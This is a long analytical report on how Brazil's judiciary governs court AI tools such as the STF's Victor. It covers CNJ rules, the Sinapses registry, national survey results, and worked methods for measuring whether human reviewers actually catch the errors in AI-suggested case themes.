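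The council then changed the committee's membership and set its rules of procedure in 2026, but did not change reviewers' duties. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amended only the article on membership. It raised the number of council members on the committee from two to three and reserved one of those seats for the member in charge of personal data. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026) gave the committee its rules of procedure, a month after the deadline for adapting old tools. The committee's first technical statement, of 27 May, led the CNJ to send courts a note on hidden instructions that could manipulate their AI systems.

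Under its rules of procedure, the committee normally decides by a simple majority of the voting members present, but it needs an absolute majority of all voting members to raise a tool's risk class or to order an impact assessment that restricts a court's autonomy. Council members, council staff, judges and representatives of judges' schools can vote. The bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats and may speak, but they cannot vote. If the driver's lawyer persuaded the bar association that a theme-matching tool belonged in the high-risk class, the association could bring the matter to the committee, and the chair alone could not dismiss it. But the voting members would come largely from the institutions that use such tools.

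### Incidents and penalties

Courts must now report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours, describing each event, its causes and the corrections made. The CNJ defines these events as incidents that harm the operation of the system, data security or the provision of services. A failure that puts hundreds of appeals under the wrong theme would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a single wrong match would, although the driver could reasonably argue that the service she received was harmed.

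The larger problem is that the 72 hours start when the court identifies the incident. If the analyst approves the wrong theme and nobody notices, the court has nothing to report. A court whose reviewers catch many errors might report more incidents than one whose reviewers miss them all, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the tool works well.

The current rules also drop the general promise of investigation and punishment in the 2020 rules. Under Article 40, the committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character". It may recommend an audit or refer what it finds to the body with power to act, so judges and staff can still face proceedings elsewhere. Some already have, over text that a machine drafted.

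The softer approach could be an improvement, because reviewers who expect punishment for a mistaken match have good reason to keep quiet about it, and a court can't learn how often they fail unless they are candid. It makes most sense if the committee uses it to collect information that people would otherwise hide.

### What no court has to measure

Resolution 615 does not require courts to calculate the share of suggestions that reviewers change or reject (the override rate), or the share of *wrong* suggestions that they change or reject (the catch rate). A court can comply with every article about human review without knowing whether its analysts would notice the page about the blocked account.

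Several provisions come close to requiring courts to measure human supervision. Under Article 39, courts must publish information on a system's performance and its risk of error, as they already had to under the 2020 rules, but a court could comply by publishing only the software's accuracy. The record of the "degree of human supervision" in Article 13 could be a detailed count of what analysts changed or one line stating that an analyst reviews every suggestion. The word "effective" in Article 3 provides the best legal argument for measurement, because it is hard to see how a court could know that supervision is effective without checking its effects. But that argument rests on a general principle, and a court could reasonably answer that the council would have asked for a number if it had wanted one.

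Judicial independence is one respectable reason for the council not to collect figures on how often each judge departs from the machine's suggestions. If it did, a judge with a high rate might come under pressure to explain it, and the machine's suggestion would slowly become the default, with judges having to justify any departure. A target for disagreement would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by making trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation.

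Courts also differ in what they use AI for, and Article 1 obliges the CNJ to respect their autonomy. A 2% override rate could be alarming for a tool that matches themes and unremarkable for one that transcribes hearings. Counting missed errors also takes qualified staff away from real cases. The CNJ asks for audits in proportion to a tool's impact, so a small court with a simple sorting tool could fairly object to doing such a count.

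However, the independence argument is weaker for triage than for judgments, because analysts work under instructions and do not have a judge's independence to protect. Even for judges, a court could publish one figure for each tool without publishing figures for individuals. The courts' autonomy is no great obstacle either, because the council could require a measurement and let the courts choose the method.

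The override rate should be easy to calculate wherever the system stores both the suggestion and the final entry, as the STF's apparently does. The catch rate takes more work. If an independent reader needs half an hour for each appeal, about what JOTA said staff took without Victor, a sample of 200 appeals would take 100 hours. A large court can spare 100 hours a year for a tool that sorts thousands of appeals, and small courts that use the same tool could share the work.

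The stronger objection to restraint is that courts classify their own tools, describe their own supervision and report the incidents they happen to notice. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) discusses the limits of this kind of self-regulation. Measuring the share of AI errors that analysts catch would give outsiders something to test. It would also help courts whose analysts review well, because they currently have no better evidence to offer than courts whose analysts review poorly.

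The council could get such figures without rewriting the resolution. Under the rules of procedure, the committee can set standard audit protocols and require regular reports on the impact and performance of AI tools. The CNJ's list of the committee's powers does not limit "performance" to the software. New general governance or monitoring duties would need an absolute majority of the voting members.

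Congress could reach further than the CNJ, since a statute could also bind the STF, which already follows the Code of Civil Procedure when it returns an appeal under a theme. Article 44 of Resolution 615 allows other laws to apply alongside the resolution. Bill 2338/2023, the main proposal for a national AI law, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version classified as high-risk some tools that help judicial authorities establish facts and apply the law, but excluded tools for administrative tasks. A theme-matching tool would therefore raise much the same dispute as under the CNJ's annex.

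## What the Sinapses registry and court surveys record

The labour court that screens the driver's appeal may use software to match it with a theme. If her lawyer wants to find out whether anyone there really checks the matches, two national sources could help: Sinapses, the CNJ's registry of court AI, and the CNJ's survey of AI projects, last held in November 2025. Neither reports how often reviewers change a suggestion, but the survey gives some idea of how many courts could produce that figure.

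### What Sinapses is

Sinapses grew out of a project at the state court of Rondônia. According to the news site Rondônia no Ar, a cooperation agreement made it a national platform in 2018, and the CNJ built on it with an ordinance on court AI in December 2020. In Resolution 615, the CNJ defines Sinapses as software for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing AI models. *Introdução à Inteligência Artificial para o Poder Judiciário* (2026), a course description from the regional labour court TRT4, compares it to a market in which courts build models and share them with other courts.

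An auditor could run a stored model on a thousand old appeals and count how often it assigns the wrong theme. That would test the software but not the reviewers. When an analyst sees "Theme 1291" and clicks "confirm", any record of that click would be in the court's own case system.

A court that drops a banned tool must also record its reasons in Sinapses. The registry could therefore show that a court gave up a tool because its staff had no power to revise the results, but it would not show that staff had the power and never used it.

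The lawyer may not be able to read a Sinapses entry. According to the CNJ's *Plataforma Sinapses / Inteligência Artificial* page, users must apply for access to the platform through an online form. The best public guide to what the CNJ knows about each tool is therefore its survey, which the council hopes a new version of Sinapses will eventually replace.

### How the CNJ surveyed the courts

The CNJ's national AI committee ran the survey. It sent courts a circular on 5 November 2025 and gave them ten days to answer, according to the minutes, *Ata N. 2395889* (2025). The later *Ata N. 2429823* (2025) mentions two questionnaires, one about the court as a whole and one about each project. Fifty-one courts replied, and 43 of them reported a total of 157 projects.

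The courts reported on themselves in the survey. *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), the CNJ's report on the courts as a whole, shows that IT staff completed 78% of the forms. These staff can say whether a system keeps logs, but most have probably never watched an analyst decide whether a petition fits a theme, and the survey had no questionnaire for analysts.

The circular went only to the 57 state, federal regional and regional labour courts. The STF did not take part, so Victor is not among the 157 projects. The list of respondents also omits the four superior courts below the STF, including the STJ, and the electoral and military courts. The CNJ could have included the STJ, which is subject to its rules.

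Six of the 57 courts did not reply. Judging by the CNJ's list of respondents, they were the state courts of Paraná and Pernambuco, two federal regional courts and two regional labour courts.

The previous survey covered 94 judicial bodies and found 140 projects, 26% more than the survey before it, according to the CNJ's *Boletim Técnico # 143* (2025). The rise from 140 to 157 projects probably understates the growth, because the later figure comes from far fewer bodies.

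The CNJ seems to have compiled the results in a hurry. The summary of its report on individual projects, *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, gives 157 as the number of projects that began in 2024 and 2025, but that is the total for all years. The yearly figures are 61 for 2024 and 67 for 2025, or 128 together. Mistakes like this do not affect the overall picture, but they are a reason not to make much of small differences.

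### What the courts said about each project

Of the 157 projects, 92 were in regular use and 38 were in testing. The CNJ did not ask how often people changed a tool's output, or how the court checked that they had read it. The table shows the closest questions it did ask.

| Question about the project | Answers | Would the answer help to detect rubber-stamping? |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? (up to five tasks) | 59 classify documents or cases, 24 group similar cases, 19 triage or assign cases | Only by showing what kind of mistake a reviewer would have to catch |
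| Who is it for? | 126 for court staff, 120 for judges | No. It shows who might review the output, but not whether they do |
| What is its risk class? | 108 low, 6 high, 1 medium, 40 not yet assessed, 2 unknown | Indirectly, because only high-risk tools need a record of human supervision |
| Does it comply with Resolution 615? | 56 fully, 40 adapting, 61 not yet assessed | No. A tool can comply even if its users approve everything |
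| Can auditors see the source code? | 95 only inside the court, 32 fully, 16 partly, 12 not at all, 2 unknown | No. The code shows how the software works |
| Are there performance reports? | 13 public, 53 internal, 21 in preparation, 70 none | Yes, if they compare suggestions with final decisions |
| Are there performance indicators? | 32 tracked regularly, 33 irregularly, 44 in preparation, 48 none | Yes, if one of them counts corrections |
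| What documents exist? | 7 mentions of a test plan, 7 of a governance report, 2 of an impact assessment | Possibly, if a document describes a test of the reviewers |
| Did users get training? | 56 full, 39 partial, 15 none, 9 in preparation, 38 not yet in production | Weakly. A trained analyst can still click "confirm" without reading |

Courts are free to choose their indicators, and their stated objectives suggest they would measure speed more often than the quality of decisions. When asked for up to three objectives per project, they named faster proceedings for 105 projects and better decisions for 51. A court that tracks only time saved could score best on that measure when its analysts don't read the petitions.

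The courts also named user resistance or cultural change 39 times as a main difficulty in their projects. Some of these users may simply be reluctant to learn a new system. But the IT department might also see an analyst as resistant for distrusting the software and insisting on opening the driver's petition, and that analyst is the most likely to find the page about the blocked account.

The risk classes deserve some suspicion because the courts rated their own tools and had reason to prefer the low class. One court placed a project in a "medium" class, which the resolution does not have. Only six projects are rated high-risk, although 52 directly support judicial work such as drafting decisions and analysing petitions. Many of the low ratings may still be right, since summarising a document or suggesting a draft can count as preparatory work. The specific duty to record the degree of human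 supervision applies only to the high-risk projects, which are about 4% of those in the survey, though that share could rise once the 40 unassessed projects are rated.

High-risk tools also need an impact assessment, but courts mentioned one only twice. This doesn't prove anyone broke the rules, because some of the six tools may have been unfinished, and courts had until March 2026 to make older tools comply.

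The courts were describing their own tools to their regulator, so they had reason to claim full compliance and nothing to gain from admitting gaps. The counts of 70 projects without performance reports and 61 without a compliance check are therefore more credible than the count of 56 projects described as fully compliant. If anything, the first two counts may be too low.

### Why so few projects are in the registry

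Courts said that 51 of the 157 projects were registered in Sinapses. They planned to register another 42 soon, did not intend to register 21, and considered the platform incompatible or the question inapplicable for 24. These answers cover 138 projects, leaving 19 unaccounted for. The committee's December minutes give the number of registered projects as 55, without explaining the difference.

On either figure, about two-thirds of the projects had no confirmed entry. Even if all 55 registered projects were in regular use, 37 of the 92 projects in use would be missing from the registry. Some of those 37 would not be in breach, because they would have been older tools whose deadline had not yet passed.

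The committee had already recorded low take-up of Sinapses in November, when it decided to reassess the platform's purpose, and it noted low engagement again in December. One likely cause is that Sinapses was designed for models that courts train themselves and can upload. More than half of the projects in the survey use generative AI, and courts most often named Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. A court that pays for access to Gemini has no model to upload. It could still describe its tool in a registry, but Sinapses is an awkward place to do so because it was built for training and distributing models.

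Because of the gaps, the driver's lawyer can conclude very little from a missing entry. The labour court may have no theme-matching tool, or it may have an unregistered one. The two survey reports do not help her find out which, because they give totals and the number of projects at some courts but do not list the tools.

### What the logs cover

In the court-level questionnaire, the CNJ asked about logs, which are the most promising source of evidence on human review. Of the 51 courts, 21 (41%) said they had a complete and auditable log of their AI systems' operations, 16 said they had a partial one, 5 said they were developing one, and 9 said they had none. But the CNJ did not ask whether the logs included both the tool's suggestion and the reviewer's final choice, and an IT department could consider a log complete if it showed only who used the tool and when.

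A separate question was about whether courts record the use of generative AI in judicial decisions. Sixteen courts (31.4%) had an automatic record, 13 (25.5%) had no specific record, and 4 were developing one. The other 18 said the question didn't apply. Excluding those 18, just under half of the courts had the automatic record that Resolution 615 requires. The question didn't cover tools like Victor.

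The committee's December minutes appear to contradict the report. In them, 28% of courts have *no* automatic record of AI use in judicial decisions, and 23% make no specific record. Whoever wrote the minutes probably used the 57 courts that received the questionnaire as the base and added a "not" by mistake. The 16 courts *with* an automatic record are 28% of 57, and the 13 without a specific record are 23%. If the "not" is a mistake, the position is worse than in the minutes, because 28% is the share of courts that have the automatic record.

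Some of the 18 courts that considered the question inapplicable may also have been too optimistic. Only one court in the survey said it did not encourage generative AI at all. Staff at a court that provides no tool of its own can still open ChatGPT in a browser, and 23 courts had no formal guidance on personal use. Twelve reported personal accounts, half of them free, as their licensing model.

The state court of Minas Gerais has its own AI assistant, which is connected to the court's case files and can summarise documents and draft decisions. Rafael Niepce, the judge who heads the court's AI committee, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that the system records which judge used it, in which case and with what instructions. An auditor with those records could see whether a judge asked for a summary of the evidence or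 for a finished judgment. The records would not cover private tools such as ChatGPT, however, and a judge's assistant elsewhere in the state told Galf that colleagues in the same chambers still use such tools without reporting it.

Judges who use private tools are supposed to inform their court, which passes the information on to the national committee. When staff use them, the head of the team is responsible for informing the court, as Queiroz explains. This system depends on self-reporting, so the least supervised cases may go unrecorded. An auditor who samples only from a court's official log would miss them.

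Human supervision appears once in the court-level survey, in a question about ethical and security concerns. The courts rated their concern about inadequate human supervision as moderate and their concern about errors and invented content as very high. These answers are hard to reconcile unless the respondents trusted reviewers to catch most of the errors. That trust may have been justified, but the survey contains no evidence for it.

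### Sinapses 2.0

In December 2025 the committee discussed a replacement called Sinapses 2.0. The platform would hold documents about AI tools, including technical, operational and governance information. Courts would update their entries continuously, so the CNJ would no longer need an annual survey. The project already had a technical team and a budget.

The plan divided the information into three parts: systems that courts develop themselves, systems that they buy or share, and how each court governs AI. The second part would solve the problem that a court using Gemini has no model to upload. No part was specifically about what reviewers do with the output, although any of them could include it. A month earlier, the committee had said that the new Sinapses should reflect the resolution's principles of transparency, auditability and human supervision, but a text box for "human supervision"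 would formally satisfy that aim.

The launch was due on 24 April 2026 at a forum in Brasília. The CNJ's advance programme, *IAJus 2026* (2026), scheduled it for the afternoon session, which was open only to in-person attendees. It is unclear whether the launch went ahead or whether courts have started using the new version.

Other plans would help the driver's lawyer more directly. In September 2025 the committee assigned one of its working groups to create a public transparency portal, according to the CNJ's *Ata N. 2349177* (2025). In November it discussed a proposal for every court to list its AI systems on its website, with the purpose and stage of each. The lawyer could at least learn from such a list whether software helped sort the appeal. Without it, she may not know that there is a match she could question.

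### Who checks the courts' answers

The CNJ presents the committee as a central supervisor. Under the rules of procedure, the committee can set deadlines for entries in Sinapses, decide how often audits take place and publish an annual report. It is also supposed to ensure that every AI system in use is audited before launch and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible".

The committee describes its own work more modestly. In September 2025 its working group on risk and audits said it would give each court a protocol for analysing its own systems, and did not intend to validate them itself. That may be the only realistic plan, because the committee's members are unpaid, do this work on top of their regular jobs, and could not audit 157 projects themselves. But it means the central supervisor mostly receives what the courts choose to tell it.

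Legal scholars have begun to criticise this weakness. Brochado and Soares examine the limits of judicial self-regulation through the impact assessment, which courts in the survey mentioned only twice. The survey partly addresses Barboza and Buss's complaint about uncontrolled stages of judging, because the council now asks about triage and precedents. The council counted six projects whose main focus was managing precedents, the group closest to theme matching. But it asked only what those tools were for and how the courts ran them, not what happened when a person accepted or rejected the software's proposal.

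The CNJ could narrow the gap by adding two questions to the project form, on how many suggestions the tool made last year and how many of them reviewers changed. A court that could not answer would at least have to say so. The answers would need careful interpretation, but the 21 courts with complete logs might be able to provide them without much work.

Until then, the most promising lead in the public record is the 53 projects whose performance reports are for internal use only. If any Brazilian court has already counted its reviewers' corrections, the figure may well be in one of those reports. The driver's lawyer could ask her labour court for its report, much as Coelho questioned the STF about Victor, and for the number of suggested themes that analysts rejected.

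## How to calculate an override rate, and what it hides

If the labour court answers the driver's lawyer, it may tell her that analysts rejected 2% of the themes its software suggested last year. Analysts who rubber-stamp suggestions could produce that figure, but so could careful analysts with a good tool. The court might also have reported 1% or 7% for the same work if it had counted differently.

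An override rate is a simple division, overrides by reviewed suggestions, but the court first has to decide what to count.

### What to count

In a hypothetical month, 1,000 appeals reach a court with a tool like Victor. The tool suggests one theme for 500 appeals, two themes for 100 and none for 400. Analysts reject everything the tool suggested in 15 appeals, 3 of which had two suggested themes. In another 30 appeals, they keep only one of the two suggested themes. A second team later changes the theme in 9 appeals where the analyst had fully accepted the suggestion. In 20 of the appeals without a suggestion, the analyst finds a theme the tool missed.

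| How the court counts | Overrides | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals where the analyst rejected everything suggested | 15 | 600 | 2.5% |
| The same, but counting each suggested theme separately | 48 | 700 | 6.9% |
| Appeals, including changes by the second team | 24 | 600 | 4.0% |
| Appeals, including partial changes by the analyst | 45 | 600 | 7.5% |
| Rejections only, but out of all appeals | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
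| Out of all appeals, with missed themes as overrides | 35 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Theme 1291 only | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| All other appeals with a suggestion | 5 | 550 | 0.9% |

The court as a whole could report anything from 1.5% to 7.5% for the same month.

**What counts as a suggestion.** Victor can suggest more than one theme for an appeal, according to *Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023), which published courts' own descriptions of their tools after visits to the STF and four other courts in 2022. If a court counts every theme separately, an analyst who picks the better of two suggestions has overridden the other, even though the tool may be meant to offer a choice. Counting by appeal makes more sense to the driver, who has only one appeal.

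Some suggestions never get a review. If an appeal arrived too late, the analyst can stop at the formal requirements without considering the theme. A court that counts the unused suggestion as accepted lowers its override rate, even though nobody agreed with the suggestion. The STJ piloted a document-indexing tool that marked its confidence in each suggestion with a traffic light. A court would also report fewer overrides if it left the red, low-confidence suggestions out of the count.

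At the STF, an analyst, the Presidency's advisers and the president can all reject a theme. Adding up their changes shows how often a suggestion survives the whole process, but not who catches the errors. In the imaginary month, the analysts made 15 of the 24 changes and the second team made 9. The total would also be 24 if the analysts had accepted everything and the second team had made every change. A court should therefore report the two stages separately, which it can do only if its system keeps the analyst's original entry after an adviser changes it.

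An override rate depends on whether partial edits count as overrides. This question arises for themes only when the tool suggests several, but it arises constantly for draft decisions, because a judge can edit a draft by moving a comma or by reversing the outcome. A sensible test is whether the change could affect what happens to the case. Dropping one of two themes would often count, because the appeal might then wait for one ruling instead of two.

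**Cases with no suggestion.** Toth, a tool at the court of the Federal District (TJDFT), recommends a procedural class and subjects for new lawsuits. According to Salomão and colleagues, it had processed 237,705 petitions by the time of their research. It recommended a class in 95% of cases and subjects in 70%, so about 71,000 petitions had no suggested subject. If the court included those petitions in the denominator, its override rate for subjects would be 30% lower without any change in how staff worked. The distortion could be larger with Victor, which covers only about 30 themes.

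Appeals without a suggestion still matter, because the tool may have missed a theme. A court should report separately how often analysts find one. Those 20 appeals help show what the tool misses and how well analysts work unaided, but not whether analysts reject wrong suggestions.

**Reporting by theme.** In the imaginary month, the average override rate is 2.5%, but the rate for Theme 1291 is 20%. The tool may keep confusing blocked accounts with employment claims, and the analysts may be correcting its mistakes. Or the analysts may misunderstand the theme. The court would want to know about either problem, but could not see it from the average. For a rare theme, a single correction among five appeals also gives 20%, so the court should publish the counts alongside the percentages.

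For a tool like Victor, the most useful main figure is probably the share of appeals with a reviewed suggestion where the analyst made a change that could affect the case. In the imaginary month, that is up to 45 of 600, depending on how many of the partial changes mattered. But stating the definition matters more than which one is chosen, because a lawyer who knows the definition and the counts can often work out the other versions.

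### Why the same rate can mean careful or careless review

An override can correct a wrong suggestion or spoil a correct one. The override rate adds the two together:

$$\text{override rate} = e \times c + (1-e) \times f$$

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, the share of its suggestions that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers override, and the wrongful override rate, *f*, is the share of *correct* suggestions that they override.

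Suppose the machine suggests themes for 10,000 appeals and reviewers override 2% of them, or 200. Assume for now that reviewers never override a correct suggestion, so *f* is zero. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, it makes 200 mistakes and the reviewers correct them all. If it errs in 10% of cases, it makes 1,000 mistakes, the reviewers correct a fifth of them, and 800 appeals go forward under the wrong theme.

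The driver's lawyer would hear "2%" from either court. A higher figure would not settle the matter either, as the last two rows of this table show:

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Wrongful override rate (*f*) | Overrides | Appeals still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 200 | 800 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,800 |

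The reviewers in the last row override one suggestion in ten regardless of whether it is right. They catch 100 of the 1,000 mistakes but override 900 of the 9,000 correct suggestions. The court would have had fewer errors if it had accepted every suggestion. Yet its override rate is five times that of the court in the first row, whose reviewers are perfect.

These numbers assume that a reviewer who rejects a wrong theme always replaces it with the right one. But an analyst might notice that Theme 1291 doesn't fit and then choose another wrong theme. The override would count as a catch even though the appeal would still be assigned to the wrong theme.

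The override rate becomes much more useful once somebody has measured the machine's error rate independently. Caught errors are only part of all overrides, so *e* × *c* cannot exceed the override rate. It follows that

$$c \le \frac{\text{override rate}}{e}$$

If the machine errs in 10% of cases and reviewers override it in 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, and at least 8% of its suggestions are wrong but accepted. If some of the overrides are themselves wrong, reviewers catch fewer errors still. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping when the measured error rate is high, but does not prove it on its own.

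A court can also reread only its overrides to check whether review reduces errors. If reviewers always choose the right theme when they change a wrong suggestion, review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of all overrides correct a mistake. In the last row of the table, only 100 of the 1,000 overrides did, so review did not reduce errors. This check takes little work because overrides are usually few, but it cannot reveal the errors that reviewers accepted.

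The same ambiguity exists when people review other people. The STF's justices used to uphold 99.4% of the refusals appealed to them, an override rate of 0.6%. The lower courts may nearly always have been right. But the justices knew about each refusal before they ruled on it, so some of the agreement may have been deference, and the override rate doesn't show how much. A court whose analysts override software in 2% of cases is not obviously less careful than the justices were.

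### What Brazilian courts have published

A brief search in Portuguese found no acceptance, rejection or edit rate from a Brazilian court, though one may exist, for example in a slide presentation or an annual report. The published percentages that most resemble an override rate all measure something else.

Toth's 95% and 70% are the easiest figures to misread. They measure how often the tool made a recommendation, and would be the same even if staff had rejected every one. For Victor, a paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias IV* (2025), a volume of legal conference papers, repeats an older figure of 93% from a 2018 source. That figure refers to sorting documents by type, while the 90% that the STF gave Coelho in 2025 concerns themes, so the difference between them is not evidence that Victor became slightly worse.

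In the descriptions that Salomão and colleagues published from the STF, the STJ and the Superior Labour Court (Tribunal Superior do Trabalho, or TST), every tool has a "yes" under human validation. The form had no question about how often that validation changed anything. The CNJ's November 2023 survey, *Pesquisa Uso de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Poder Judiciário* (2024), had 51 questions. Its listed topics included the validation and retraining of models, but not the acceptance or rejection of their suggestions.

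One reason for the gap may be the way courts divide the work. The STJ told the researchers that its AI office could hardly measure the impact of Athos, a tool that finds similar cases, because this would mean auditing other units of the court, which was outside the office's remit. The people who build a tool can test it, but they may have no authority to examine how other departments use it. Managers in those departments have that authority, but they may not have the data or much interest in checking.

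Miranda wrote in 2025 that there appeared to be no assessment of how effective Victor, VitórIA and MARIA were in the STF's judicial work. But he also wrote that observations of Victor's accuracy and limitations led the court to develop other ways of grouping similar cases. So someone at the court has probably looked at how Victor's suggestions turned out, whether or not they calculated an override rate.

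### Two readings of Victor's 90%

The STF reported to Coelho that 90% of Victor's matches for its busiest themes were correct, but did not define a correct match. How much the figure shows about human review depends on that definition.

If staff judged each suggestion after seeing it, the 90% is close to an acceptance rate, and analysts override about 10% of suggestions on the busiest themes. That would be mildly encouraging, because it would mean they don't confirm everything automatically, but the catch rate would still be unknown. If Victor were wrong in 25% of cases, analysts who overrode 10% of its suggestions would catch at most 40% of its errors and accept at least 15 wrong themes in every 100 suggestions.

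Alternatively, the court may have compared Victor's suggestions with themes that people had assigned without seeing those suggestions. The 90% would then measure Victor's accuracy, with an error rate of about 10%, but the override rate could not be calculated from it, because analysts might reject all of the wrong suggestions or none.

Salomão and colleagues provide some evidence for an acceptance rate. In 2022 the STF reported that it monitored Victor's performance in real time. A court can easily do this by comparing Victor's suggestions with the themes that analysts enter as they work. With blind labels, someone would have to classify a constant stream of new appeals without seeing those suggestions. The evidence is thin, since it is a one-line answer on a form from three years before the STF replied to Coelho, but it fits the court's statement that legal experts among Victor's users do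 the curation.

In the same form, the STF said that staff review Victor's suggestions the same way they analyse appeals without one, so the court could not yet measure a relevant gain in productivity. If seeing a suggestion had no influence on analysts, their acceptance rate would be about as good as a blind test, and the distinction would be unimportant. But a suggestion may influence people who believe they are working as usual, which is the reason to examine human review.

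It is also unclear which measure the 90% refers to. The STF told the researchers that it evaluated Victor by precision and by F1, a score that combines precision with recall. If the 90% is precision, 10% of the suggested themes are wrong. If it is F1, the share could be quite different. A precision of 98% and a recall of 83% give an F1 of about 90%, and so does the reverse, so either 2% or 17% of the suggestions could be wrong. If analysts overrode 2% of the suggestions, they could have caught every error in the first case, but in the second they would have missed at least 15 wrong themes in every 100 suggestions.

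The STF could probably clear up much of this by matching Victor's stored inferences with the analysts' forms and counting the differences for each theme. Coelho asks who keeps the inferences, where and for how long. If the court deletes them after a year or overwrites them when it updates the model, it can compare the two only for recent appeals.

### When accepted suggestions become the correct answers

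To test a tool, a court needs appeals for which it already knows the right theme. The easiest source is its own case system, where every closed appeal has a final entry. But if analysts made those entries after seeing the tool's suggestions, the test partly compares the tool with itself.

In the earlier example, the court's machine errs in 10% of 10,000 appeals and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors. The final entries therefore differ from the machine's suggestions in 200 appeals and match them in the other 9,800. A test against those entries would put the machine's accuracy at 98%, although its true accuracy is 90%. Accuracy measured this way is 100% minus the override rate, so it would be 100% in a court where nobody checked anything.

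This creates perverse incentives. If the reviewers started catching every error, measured accuracy would fall from 98% to 90%, and a manager who watched only that number might conclude that the tool had gotten worse or that the reviewers had become difficult.

Retraining can make the damage last. The 800 wrong themes enter the records as correct answers, and the developers use the records to train the next version. Reviewers mostly miss plausible mistakes, which tend to resemble one another, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore them than if they were scattered at random. If analysts confirm Theme 1291 for a hundred drivers with blocked accounts, the new model is trained on a hundred cases wrongly labelled with that theme. It will then suggest the theme for the next such driver with more confidence, and a test against the same records will count that suggestion as correct.

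A wrong label could spread through one of the STJ's tools without any retraining. The tool suggests subjects for incoming cases by finding the most similar rulings among 3,804,363 that are already labelled. According to Salomão and colleagues, newly labelled rulings join this collection as soon as the court assigns the case to a justice. If a staff member accepts a wrong subject in the morning, the tool could suggest it for a similar case that afternoon. Corrections spread just as quickly, so the design works well when reviewers are attentive. The STJ reports that the tool has improved the quality of its subject data. The harm from a wrong label is probably limited, since the labels largely serve national statistics.

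The loop matters more when a tool predicts decisions. Bem-te-vi, a tool at the TST, helps each justice's office sort its cases and predicts, among other things, whether an appeal will succeed. The court trained it on two years of each justice's decisions. If an office relies on the predictions and the court later retrains the tool on newer decisions, the tool will partly learn from decisions it influenced. The TST described Bem-te-vi as subject to human validation but not auditable.

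Victor's original training data did not have this problem. The developers used 22,000 petitions from 2014 to 2017, before the tool existed, so staff had assigned the themes without its help. Those labels may contain human errors, but not errors caused by Victor's suggestions. However, the STF told the researchers that Victor needs constant retraining to keep up with the most frequent themes and to add new ones. The first labels for a new theme avoid the problem, because analysts have been matching it without suggestions, but recent labels for a theme that Victor already covers come from people who saw its suggestions.

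RAFA 2030, which labels the STF's cases by UN Sustainable Development Goal, shows why growing agreement between staff and a tool can mislead. The tool learned from staff labels, and developers adjust it after staff validate its results. The court sees this as an advantage because people interpret the goals differently and the tool makes the labels more uniform. That may be true, but the labels would also become more uniform if staff and the tool repeated the same mistakes.

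Courts can avoid most of this by recording whether reviewers saw a suggestion before choosing a label, then testing the tool only on labels from reviewers who had not seen one. Labels made by clicking "confirm" are doubtful, but corrections can still go into training, since an analyst who rejects a suggestion has usually thought about it.

### Substitutes for an override rate

Without an override rate, the driver's lawyer could look for other signs that reviewers miss errors. Successful challenges by parties are the most convincing, because a judge has considered the match after hearing both sides. If her court has agreed in several cases that the appeal did not belong under Theme 1291, its analysts approved at least that many wrong matches.

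But challenges give only a minimum count of errors, since many parties never notice an error or have no reason to contest it. A judge may also defer to the original classification, so an unsuccessful challenge doesn't prove the match was right.

A court could also count the appeals whose theme changed later. This can uncover errors that no party noticed, but the court's own records would make missed matches look more common than wrong ones even if both were equally frequent. Missed matches can still come to light at the STF, while wrongly matched appeals have left the court. Some changes don't reflect mistakes, for example when the court creates a more suitable theme after the analyst has reviewed the appeal. Recent months will always look better than older ones because there has been less time for corrections.

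The time an analyst spends on a screen can occasionally prove that a review was empty, since nobody can check a petition in two seconds. In less extreme cases, it is weak evidence. A long interval may mean that the analyst read the whole file or was away from the desk. A fairly short one may be enough, since analysts concentrate on a few documents. The CONPEDI paper says that, in practice, human staff do not read the entire file either. If managers start judging people by screen time, analysts will also learn to leave the page open.

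Comparing times within the same office would be more informative. If analysts spend ten minutes on an appeal without a suggestion and thirty seconds on one with a suggestion, they are not reviewing both in the same way. The suggestions might legitimately save time on easy cases, so the court would have to check whether the quick confirmations were right.

For draft decisions, a court can calculate the edit distance, which is the fewest characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the machine's draft into the final text. Dividing it by the draft's length gives a rough percentage of change. Software can do this for thousands of decisions overnight, and a distance of zero at least identifies the drafts that nobody altered.

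However, the number of characters a judge changes is a poor measure of how much the edit matters. In Portuguese, a judge who agrees to consider an appeal writes *conheço do recurso*, and one who refuses writes *não conheço do recurso*. Adding or deleting *não* and the space after it changes four characters, or 0.04% of a 10,000-character draft, but reverses the result. A judge who rewrites three paragraphs for style may change 15% of the text without changing the result.

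Standard drafts cause the opposite problem. If an analyst removes the driver's appeal from Theme 1291, the system may replace the entire draft, and the edit distance will be very large even though the analyst changed only one entry on a form. If the analyst confirms the wrong theme, the distance will be zero, as it would be for a correct match. Somebody has to read the edits to tell which ones matter.

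## How much time each case gets, and what happens when cases are decided in batches

In 2018 the STF's staff needed about half an hour to sort each new case. This estimate is based on the page-classification paper by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, which reports that the court received roughly 42,000 cases every six months and that people spent about 22,000 hours sorting them.

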